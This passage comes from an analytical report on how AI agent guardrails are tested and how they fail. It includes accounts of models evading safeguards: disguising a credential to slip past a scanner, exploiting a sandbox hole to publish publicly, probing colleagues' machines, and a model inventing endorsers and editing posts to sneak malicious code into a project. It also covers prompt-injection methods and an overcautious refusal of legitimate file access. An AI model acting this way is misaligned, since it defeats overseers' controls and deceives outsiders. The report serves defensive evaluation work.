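This is close to the combined 7%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. But Anthropic doesn't report the false positive rate after the changes, or the number of attacks, which is needed to calculate a confidence interval. A guard can always catch more attacks by blocking more of everything, so a retest should also replay harmless traffic.

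Apollo Research also raises the question of when a guard should step in. If an agent writes a harmful script and later runs it, a guard could block either step. A test that requires a block at the first step would record a miss for a guard that blocks the second, even though that guard prevented the harm. Testers need to decide before they start how late a block can come and still count.

Testing a guardrail is harder for outsiders who don't have the developer's help. *Ajar* (2026) describes a test of auto mode, which is available only inside Claude Code. The researchers couldn't send it an action to judge directly, so they had to get the agent to propose one. When they put the instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because the calls looked like the user's own requests. They then moved the instruction to the system prompt, but the agent still never proposed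 some of the calls, so auto mode was tested on fewer cases than the other guards.

### Running silently alongside production

Before letting a guard block anything, a developer can run it on live actions without enforcing its verdicts. Unlike a replay, this covers current tasks and tools and shows how often the guard times out under real load. If the guard flags actions far more often than it did in the replay, the recorded traffic was probably unrepresentative.

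Anthropic tested its weapons classifiers this way on a month of chatbot traffic, but published results for agent guards are hard to find. Where people still approve actions by hand, the developer can compare their decisions with the guard's. Disagreements are worth reviewing, but the person isn't always right.

A silent run can't show how the agent reacts to a block. It also doesn't protect anyone, so the existing safeguards have to stay on.

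### Monitoring after release

The developer of a deployed guard can easily count blocks but has to search for misses. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, treats the denials in about 10% of Gusto's sessions as evidence that auto mode is useful. But those denials could all be false alarms, and the figure doesn't count dangerous actions that auto mode allowed. The companies in the article are also satisfied customers whom Anthropic chose to feature.

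To estimate misses, someone has to review actions the guard allowed. With two-stage guards like auto mode, it makes sense to start with actions that the first stage flagged and the second cleared. Going by the error rates Anthropic published in March, dangerous actions are about 18 times as common among these as among actions the first stage let through. The reviewer still needs a random sample of everything else, including edits that never reach the judge, to find the dangers that both stages miss.

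Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how severe the harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

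This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users choose their own mode. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that when he works on production infrastructure, he turns off auto mode and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because the work is riskier.

Comparing only flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 60 of which involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 952 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then serious harm occurs in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, the same shares Anthropic reported. The safety systems might flag more auto mode sessions for minor reasons, for instance because people leave the agent running for longer. A fair comparison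 would assign sessions to a mode at random and count serious harm across all of them, flagged or not.

### Which evidence is independent

Ji and colleagues describe their test as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic made the changes that followed Apollo's attacks, so its miss rates may not apply to the current version. Young tested other organisations' guards, but only on prompts, not on agent actions.

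Apollo's exercise was partly independent. Outsiders designed the attacks and kept some of them secret, but they worked with Anthropic, and Anthropic is the only source for the miss rates. In the tester study, the vendor recorded people's decisions, but Anthropic commissioned the work and published the results. The replay, the synthetic leaks and the comparison of flagged sessions are Anthropic's own work.

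The academic benchmarks are not fully independent, because AgentDoG, ATBench and StepGuard all come from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and share some researchers. In this case the shared origin makes AgentDoG's poor results more credible, since its developers had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

### An acceptance checklist

A developer who is deciding whether to switch on a guard could require the following:

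1. Before testing, write down which actions count as dangerous, when the guard must block them, and the highest acceptable false positive and miss rates.
2. Use public benchmarks only to rule out weak guards. Run the same agent with and without each guard, and record completed tasks as well as successful attacks.
3. Replay several thousand of your own agent's tool calls and check every block by hand.
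4. Test at least 300 different dangerous actions that have never appeared in public or in training, with a harmless counterpart for each. Report the misses for each type of danger with a confidence interval, and count missing or unreadable verdicts as failures.
5. Have outsiders attack the guard, fix what they find, and let them retest it with attacks you haven't seen. Then repeat the replay to see whether false alarms have increased.
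6. Run the guard silently on live traffic for a few weeks, with the existing safeguards on.
7. After release, regularly review a random sample of allowed actions, and repeat the tests whenever the guard, its rules or the agent changes.

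## How guardrails fail and how the failure shows

A guard can pass its acceptance tests and still fail in use. The operator then has to infer the cause from indirect signs, because a stalled task looks much the same whether the guard blocked it correctly, blocked it wrongly because of a single word, or never received the input it was supposed to check.

### Blocking harmless work

Prompt injection detectors often flag harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks, such as "override". A detector can get most training labels right by learning those words, without learning what makes an attack harmful. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on ordinary harmless prompts and on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three such trigger words. They then removed the trigger words and ran the detectors again.

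| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the cleaner comparison because only the trigger words differ. The trigger words explain most of ProtectAI's extra false alarms but only about a fifth of Lakera Guard's, so something else about these prompts also caused Lakera Guard to flag them. FMOPS and Deepset flagged about two-thirds of ordinary harmless prompts, which makes them unusable for blocking.

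General guard models do better on this kind of prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite, the worst it compared, flagged 2 of 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word and 12 of 113 with three, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none. A guard that never flags anything would also score zero, so these figures mean little without a miss rate. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) also found false flags on harmless prompts from public collections, so the problem isn't limited to prompts with planted trigger words.

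Tests built from alarming-looking prompts overstate how often users will meet a false alarm. Most versions of the guard in *PGuard* (2026) flagged 13.6% to 15.4% of harmless queries in two such tests, but the versions averaged only 3.7% to 5.1% on harmless text queries from real traffic. At the real-traffic rates, someone who sends 25 harmless messages a day would still be blocked about once a day.

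A guard that judges tool calls can raise a false alarm just because the agent uses a sensitive tool, much as a text filter can because of a trigger word. In an online shop, a guard with this fault would treat every refund as suspicious, including legitimate ones. Zheng and colleagues examined StepGuard's 307 false alarms and found that 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. In another 25.7%, the agent had met something suspicious and dealt with it safely.

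Guards that rely on wording also miss harmful requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a test of four guards on 647 harmful requests, each written at three levels of bluntness. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 15% of the mildest. The model protected by the guards refused nearly all the blunt versions without their help but answered 340 of the mild ones. The guards caught between 4% and 55% of those 340. An operator should therefore check how many of a guard's flags are for requests the agent would have refused anyway.

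The clearest sign of over-blocking is a call that the task authorises but the guard never releases, followed by a failed task. A high number of blocks isn't proof by itself. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compares two guards on 1,242 harmless sessions each. Tool-Guard blocked something in 2.6% of sessions, and every call it blocked was unauthorised. Policy-Guard blocked something in 24.7%. Of its 374 blocked calls, 52 were unauthorised, and 175 were authorised calls that it held until the agent completed a step such as getting the user's confirmation. The other 147 were authorised calls that it never released. These fell in 101 sessions, 100 of which failed. Failures rose from 91 without a guard to 174 with Policy-Guard.

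Moving a guard's threshold only trades missed attacks for blocked harmless sessions, or the reverse. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a guard could respond to a call at several levels of severity, and only the highest blocked it. Counting the milder responses as blocks too would have cut successful attacks from 19.6% to 3.2%, but raised the share of harmless sessions blocked from 3.6% to 14.6%. More training doesn't always avoid this trade-off. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) added training data six times and changed the training objective once. Repeatedly, the guard either caught more disguised harmful requests but blocked more disguised harmless ones, or blocked fewer harmless ones but missed more harmful ones.

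A guard can also weigh a harmful and a harmless reading of a request before deciding, since "kill" might mean ending a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that one such guard, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and had a higher F1 than the guards it was compared with. A developer can instead add an exception to a judge's written rules, but the judge may not apply it. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges. The judges could learn from new information, but were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe. Developers should therefore test a new exception on a case it is meant to allow.

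Some of the lost work comes from how the agent reacts to a block. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a coding agent with 15 guardrails learned from past failures. Reviewers counted 129 cases in which the guardrails prevented something unsafe, and in 100 of them the agent still finished all the harmless work. Across the whole test, 55 runs lost some harmless work that was still feasible, mainly because the agent stopped too early. Explaining the block helps some agents more than others. Sankar and colleagues tested a guard that told the agent which rule it had broken and gave it a hint. Compared with no guard, the effect on task success ranged from a gain of 4.4 percentage points for a 2-billion-parameter model to a loss of 6.5 points for a 27-billion-parameter one.

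### Harm spread over many steps

A guard that judges tool calls one at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models hit a sandbox limit, they stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

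In one case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognised it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, and the evasion was visible only in the full sequence.

The model told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. Operators can't rely on a model to disclose this, but they can look for cases where a model was blocked and then tried another way to get the same result. An unusually long series of attempts to get past one obstacle is another warning sign.

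OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like this. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions. It also gave users a clearer view of the model's actions and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

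Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the model's unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. The improvement is hard to measure because OpenAI published no counts and the model didn't always repeat its original actions in the replay.

The severity ratings are also debatable. In one missed case, the model's commands kept hanging, and it tried to stop every process it was allowed to stop on the machine. The attempt timed out, but it could have destroyed other work if it had succeeded. In another, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to reach colleagues' machines without a good reason.

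By 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards, but the period was short and there were few users. The first version was also deliberately cautious, and the company was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### Leniency towards the agent's own actions

Some developers have the agent check its own work so they don't have to run a separate guard. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears to be their own.

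The study compared three arrangements across ten models. In the first, the model rated an action given in the user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the second, the action appeared as the model's own previous message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

In one experiment, a model rated code patches that the researchers could check by running software tests. When it rated them in a new conversation, it scored a correct patch above an incorrect one about 99% of the time. When it rated a patch it had just written, this fell to 92% if the rating was requested in a follow-up question and 89% if it was given in the same response as the patch. Ratings rose most for incorrect patches, which are the ones a guard needs to be strict about.

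The effect on decisions can be large. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch that followed a prompt injection. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the leak of a confidential document a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just sent the document itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

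An action's position in the conversation affects the model's rating far more than any statement about who produced the action. When the action was in the user's message, telling the model that it had written the patch typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Letting the model reason more didn't consistently help.

An ordinary test can miss this bias completely. When the test used fixed examples from another model, ratings in the follow-up and same-response arrangements again separated correct from incorrect patches 99% of the time. To detect the bias, a developer has to test the guard on actions the agent has just taken, in the same format as in production. In a running system, the operator can resubmit a sample of approved actions in new conversations. If the risk ratings rise, the guard has probably been too lenient.

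Starting a new conversation also remedies this bias, but it takes more compute because the guard can't reuse the computation from the agent's session. Claude Code and Codex both run the guard as a separate call. Anthropic's self-assessments of chatbot conversations do reuse the session's computation, but they may suffer less from this bias because they look for misuse by the user.

A separate judge may still be closely related to the agent, since both companies use their own models as agent and judge. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models preferred text from similar models, but preferring a text is different from excusing a dangerous action. In their own experiments, the bias shrank or disappeared for most actions by other models.

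*Chain-of-Models* (2026) gives some indirect evidence for using a judge from another developer. A Qwen model answered 66.5% of factual questions correctly when they came with a misleading appeal to authority, and 74.0% when a second Qwen model checked its answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o was a better checker than the second Qwen model for three of the four kinds of misleading cue. These results concern shared errors on factual questions, and neither study measured whether a Claude judge is lenient towards a Claude agent. Auto mode's most common known miss has a different cause: the judge detects the danger but wrongly infers that the user consented.

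### Wrong predictions

A predictive guardrail estimates where an action will lead before the agent takes it. This could stop a harmful sequence while the agent can still avoid the outcome. Two research groups tested the idea and came to different conclusions.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, borrowed their method from control theory, the study of how to keep machines such as aircraft within safe limits. Their guard, ReGuard, first needs a safety margin m, a number that is negative whenever something has gone wrong. For a car, m is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The value of a situation is then:

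V = max (over all ways of acting) of min (over all future moments) of m

V is the smallest margin the car will have if the agent does everything it can to stay safe. If V is negative, a crash is unavoidable, even if the car hasn't hit anything yet. The guard therefore has to act while V is still positive.

ReGuard learns to estimate this value for each possible action by trial and error in a simulator. For an action a in situation z, training moves its estimate Q towards:

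Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) × m′ + γ × min(m′, max Q(z′, a′))

Here m′ and z′ are the margin and the situation after the action, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The minimum makes the current value of Q reflect the worst future margin, and γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the future counts. When Q falls to zero or below, ReGuard replaces the agent's action with the safest known action.

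In the driving simulator, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it chose the actions. A version with access to the simulator's exact state did so in 85.2%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5% of runs on the same task. ReGuard also improved the success rates of three other models when it took over only in dangerous moments.

A comparison guard trained only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash intervened too late for recovery, even with a good recovery system. ReGuard was overconfident and identified in advance only 56% of the actions from which its recovery failed.

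Pandya and colleagues also tested whether ReGuard could keep a shopping cart under a $50 budget. ReGuard and GPT-4o, which had no special training, each succeeded in seven of eight cases. The Llama models without special training succeeded in four or five. Eight cases are too few to rank the guards.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts written by general language models. In the main experiment, the same model acted as both agent and forecaster. The agent either had no forecasts, could request them, or had to pass a check that blocked actions with risky forecasts and prompted a revision. The table gives scores out of 100 on a set of office-style digital tasks. The safety score measures how well the agent kept to its limits on tools, resources and information.

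| Agent | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, optional forecasts | Safety, enforced forecasts | Completion, no forecasts | Completion, enforced forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Enforced forecasts improved safety for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but task completion fell for three of them. The models also processed about 6.3 times as much text. Optional forecasts had little consistent effect, partly because agents asked for them in fewer than half of the runs.

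On simulated household tasks, enforced forecasts improved the results of only one of the four agents, Gemini. Its share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0%, while the other three agents' shares fell slightly or moderately. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since GPT-5.6-Terra scored 5.5 points lower with optional forecasts than with none, even though it never asked for one.

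Across seven models, the forecasters missed many risky actions, but their accuracy often looked good because most actions were safe. Recall was usually worse for later actions than for the agent's next one, even though catching later harm is the main reason to use forecasts.

When Zhao and colleagues then replaced the forecasts' explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose by a further 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. The agent therefore didn't need a relevant explanation to stay safe. The forecasts may still have helped, because the system kept the original risk judgement and used it to block actions.

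When the researchers reversed that judgement too, safety reached 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does hardly anything breaks few rules, so operators should check how much work the agent completes when its safety score rises. They should also test whether scrambled forecasts produce the same score as real ones.

Replacing the forecast with the action's observed result in a separate copy of the environment barely changed Qwen's safety score, which was 84.7, because the agent still broke rules in later steps. Observed effects helped Caper much more, probably because its tests concerned harm caused by a single command. Some agents also treated a forecast of no risk as confirmation, and one agent published material without checking it further.

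Training is a likely reason the two groups reached different conclusions. ReGuard learned from the actual outcomes of its actions, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked general models to predict outcomes without such training, and both groups found that untrained models often predict danger badly. The conclusions may also differ because the dangers ReGuard dealt with were easier to define. A program can measure a distance or a cart total exactly, but it can't so easily decide whether a report reveals private information.

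Finally, ReGuard supplies the safe action itself, whereas Zhao and colleagues' agents had to understand the warning and find an alternative. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations. ReGuard also needs a realistic simulator and a fixed definition of failure, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge are often unavailable for agents.

### Faults in installation

A guard can classify content correctly while the software around it fails to act on the result. In the bounty for the prototype Constitutional Classifiers, one report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues then found that the output classifier had flagged harmful content, but a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, perhaps a hundred words. Output that reaches the user after the flag is the sign of this fault. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers should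 attack the surrounding software as well as the classifiers.

The opposite fault is a guard that never receives the input. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes two text-only guards in a system that also accepted images. The software dropped the image before calling the guards. They blocked none of the 100 harmful inputs, 100 difficult harmless inputs and 100 ordinary ones, although they distinguished harmful from harmless text normally. Identical results on harmful and harmless inputs suggest a broken connection rather than poor detection, so retraining the guard wouldn't fix the problem. An agent that works from screenshots could have the same fault.

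Sandboxes can also have faults. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its long-running model had found a faster way to train a small language model for a public competition. The model's instructions were to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but it followed the competition's instructions, which asked for a public submission on GitHub. Although the sandbox was supposed to prevent outside access, the model found a vulnerability in it after an hour and published the results.

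OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The failure was in the sandbox, not in a guard's judgment of the upload. Earlier models had given up on the submission without finding a vulnerability, so a sandbox that contains one model may not contain a more persistent successor. This model spent an hour trying to get out of the sandbox, and a monitor could have acted on those attempts.

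Users sometimes let agents bypass guardrails. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal Codex users had let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed the agent to start a second Codex session with protections off. Frequent approval requests had encouraged such shortcuts, and a guard that blocks too much could do the same. Fewer blocks may therefore mean that users are bypassing the guard. An operator can check by reviewing standing permissions and counting the sessions that run with protections off.

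### Attackers who adapt

Most fixed test sets contain attacks that somebody wrote without access to the guard under test. A real attacker can observe what the guard blocks and try something else, so the miss rate on a fixed set usually understates the risk. If a guard misses 5% of attempts and an attacker makes 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

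An attacker who learns from each failed attempt should do even better. Guards can also lose accuracy on new prompts that nobody has tailored to evade them, as Young's test showed for Qwen3Guard.

Codex's reviewer denied nearly all the synthetic prompt injections in three categories, but Trębacz and colleagues report that their testers could still mislead it. In Anthropic's seven-day public test in February 2025, no one passed every question until the last two days, although the classifiers had not changed.

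An attacker who is adapting to the guardrail may appear in the logs as a series of denials for similar actions, followed by an approval. Ending the session after repeated denials gives the attacker fewer attempts, but the attacker can start a new session, so the operator also needs to connect attempts across sessions. Narrow credentials and spending limits still reduce the damage when an attack gets through.

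## Choosing between runtime checks and safety training

Developers can catch an attack at the tool call, or train the agent to ignore the attack so that it never proposes the call. Large developers do both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, describes combining trained refusals with separate classifiers and detection of misuse after the fact. Smaller teams often have to put most of their effort into one approach.

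### How developers train safety into an agent

Developers can train an agent to give safer answers using preference pairs, as they do with a guard. People can pick the better answer in each pair, or a model can pick it by applying written principles, as in Constitutional AI. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers published in 2024, trains a model on the text of the safety rules so that it can recall the relevant ones and reason about them before it answers. The model resembles a judge that reads rules at run time, except that it judges itself and nothing outside it checks the result.

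Other methods target prompt injection. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary requests with a second instruction planted in the data, pairing a better output with a worse one for each request. In one example, the user wants a Python function that tests whether a number is prime, and the data also contains the question "Do dinosaurs exist?" The better output is the function, and the worse one answers the question. The model therefore learns to carry on with the user's task rather than refuse it. Software can build these pairs without human labels.

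Including the worse output in training made a large difference. StruQ, an earlier method, trained only on correct answers, and more than half of attacks still succeeded against it when software optimised their wording. SecAlign cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8% on Llama-3-8B, although its training examples contained only simple attacks. SecAlign assumes that the surrounding software marks which text comes from outside, and it doesn't help when the user is the attacker.

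A guard model is also trained, but its job and inputs differ from the agent's. It acts after the agent has chosen an action and before the action runs.

### The agent and the guard in the same test

The evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026 allows a rough comparison of the two layers. The testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, 10 times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

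| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

An attack has to get past both layers, so:

success rate = share of attacks the agent acts on × share of those the guard misses

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review stopped about 69% of the attacks that the agent would have carried out, letting through 31% (5.83 / 19.03). It would have had to stop about 99.5% to bring Sol down to the rate of the unguarded Claude models. In this test, using a more resistant agent prevented more attacks than adding a guard.

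The effect of auto mode was too small to measure. If the three Claude models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, each faced all 720 attempts, an average success rate of 0.09% means about two successes in 2,160. Even if the guard did nothing, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing no successes in another 2,160 attempts. The result also doesn't identify which part of the Claude models' training made them so resistant, because they differ from GPT-5.6 Sol in many ways.

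The comparison has several limits. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so neither company's current models faced attacks tailored to them. The attacks might still work better on Opus 4.7's successors than on an OpenAI model, which would make Claude's result more impressive, but Anthropic may also have trained the newer models against weaknesses it found in the old one. Both agents used the same browser tools, supplied by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI has also since released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the results. Willison called Anthropic's statements "big claims" and wrote that he would love to believe the company had solved the problem.

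Another benchmark supports the same ranking of the models, but it also shows that Claude is not immune. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures showing that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 15 would have succeeded about 38% of the time, so some scenarios must be much harder to exploit than others. Schneier, a security researcher, adds that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

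The choice of model also mattered more than the guard in the tool-call experiment by Verma and colleagues. GPT-5.3 carried out unsafe calls in 16.8% of runs without a guard and 13.2% with a check on each call, while GPT-5.2 did so in 8.0% of runs without a guard. GPT-5.3 had done better than GPT-5.2 when the researchers scored written answers, so an improvement in what a model writes may not carry over to what it does. Verma and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.3 is more likely to call tools of every kind because it was designed for coding agents.

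Attacks in bug reports show how much an agent's safety can depend on the model. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, summarises a test in which Singh, Yang and Chen gave coding agents malicious requests written as ordinary reports. Of these requests, 66.5% got past every safeguard in Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. None of the rejections came from defences in the software around the model. How far this applies to auto mode or Auto-review depends on whether those reviewers were switched on during the test.

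### What defence training can cost

Resistance to attacks is of little use if the agent stops doing its job. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested for this problem by comparing ordinary open models with versions trained to resist injections on 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, with a limit of 10 steps each. The tasks contained no real attacks, but at each step the software had a 30% chance of adding an attack-like phrase to the tool result.

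| Model | Defence training | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

An agent takes its first action before it has read any tool result, so the added phrases can't explain those failures. When asked to find a quarterly report, the SecAlign version of Llama replied that it couldn't access files, even though it had tools to do so. The software asked it to try again, but it kept refusing until it ran out of steps. The StruQ version of Llama, however, completed most tasks even though it rarely produced a valid first action.

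Li and Zhao's own training data probably caused many of the refusals. In their sample preference pair, the user asks for a file's contents, and the file includes a planted instruction. In the preferred answer, the model declines to follow the instruction but doesn't give the user the contents. In the original SecAlign, the preferred answer would have completed the user's request.

The original method also damages agents, for a different reason. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that applying it to Llama-3.3-70B reduced completion of AgentDojo tasks from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training examples always had the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction can be the user's request, which follows the system prompt, and the model then returned an empty answer.

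Meta-SecAlign places nearly half of the planted instructions at the beginning instead. It also trains the model on answers that the model itself wrote beforehand, whereas SecAlign used answers from an older model with a different style. With both changes, Llama-3.3-70B completed 84.5% of the tasks, and the attack success rate fell to 1.9%, from 14.7% before any defence training. The gain in completed tasks is specific to this model, which had often repeated itself or failed to call a tool before the training. For Qwen3.6-27B, task completion fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, and the attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

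*The Autonomy Tax* is therefore better evidence that the training data was faulty than that safety training must make agents less capable. The models it tests have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are several generations old. The most recent method it covers, Meta-SecAlign, came within one percentage point of the ordinary Llama model. Leading companies don't publish their training recipes, but their models can be both capable and resistant to attacks. In the Meta-SecAlign comparison, GPT-5 completed 80.4% of AgentDojo tasks with an attack success rate of 0.2%, though these results include the effect of any protection OpenAI runs around the model.

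Li and Zhao also conclude that defence training makes models less secure. On 289 harmful prompts, the SecAlign version of Llama refused 26.7%, while the ordinary version refused 82.7%. But the researchers had selected 160 of those prompts because an ordinary model refused them and a defence-trained one complied, so much of the drop comes from the selection. Also, many of the prompts were harmful requests from the user, which SecAlign isn't designed to stop.

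A developer who trains an agent to resist prompt injections should still test it on complete harmless tasks afterwards. The first SecAlign paper reported almost no loss of usefulness, but a loss became clear only when researchers tested larger models as agents.

### What agents did with their classifiers off

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show some limits of safety training. In July 2026, AISI gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It also gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools.

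AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code and, when someone objected, edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

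These models had safety training, and AISI says it had previously been unclear whether such models needed to be told not to deceive outsiders. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet. Safety training didn't reliably make up for the missing instructions.

The 9 in 43 figure doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. Most of the actions came from one long effort, and later agents found and reused accounts left over from it. AISI also can't say when the agent understood that its targets were real.

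AISI describes no matched runs with the classifiers on, so nobody can tell from this incident how many of the actions the classifiers would have stopped. Even matched runs might be hard to interpret, because the assigned task was itself hacking and the classifiers could have ended the runs before the agents had a chance to misbehave. A better comparison would add a guard that allows attacks on the simulated network and blocks everything else. Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising, given that the agents had no network sandbox. A fixed limit on connections would have prevented these actions whatever the agents intended.

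AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, again with the classifiers off. Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (2026) reports that in another simulation, with 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. A newer model can therefore behave better overall and still be more likely to take a particular dangerous action.

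### How the two approaches compare

Guards are quicker to repair than safety training. A developer can often fix a missed attack by giving the judge more facts, as Anthropic did after Apollo Research's tests. Retraining an agent can change its behaviour on every task, so the developer has to retest all of it. A company that uses another provider's model through an online service may have to wait for the provider to retrain it. Meta-SecAlign is a partial exception, because its defence is a small set of added weights whose strength the operator can adjust without further training. A weaker setting makes the agent slightly more useful and more vulnerable.

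Training usually costs less per action, since a trained agent needs no extra computation when it runs. If training costs F once and a guard costs c for each action, training becomes cheaper after this many actions:

N = F / c

If safety training and testing cost $20,000 and each runtime check costs a fifth of a cent, the two options cost the same after 10 million actions, but each later repair to the agent costs another $20,000. This comparison leaves out delay, which only the runtime checks add. Anthropic says auto mode's classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call, and it no longer charges Claude Code subscribers on its individual and team plans for those tokens.

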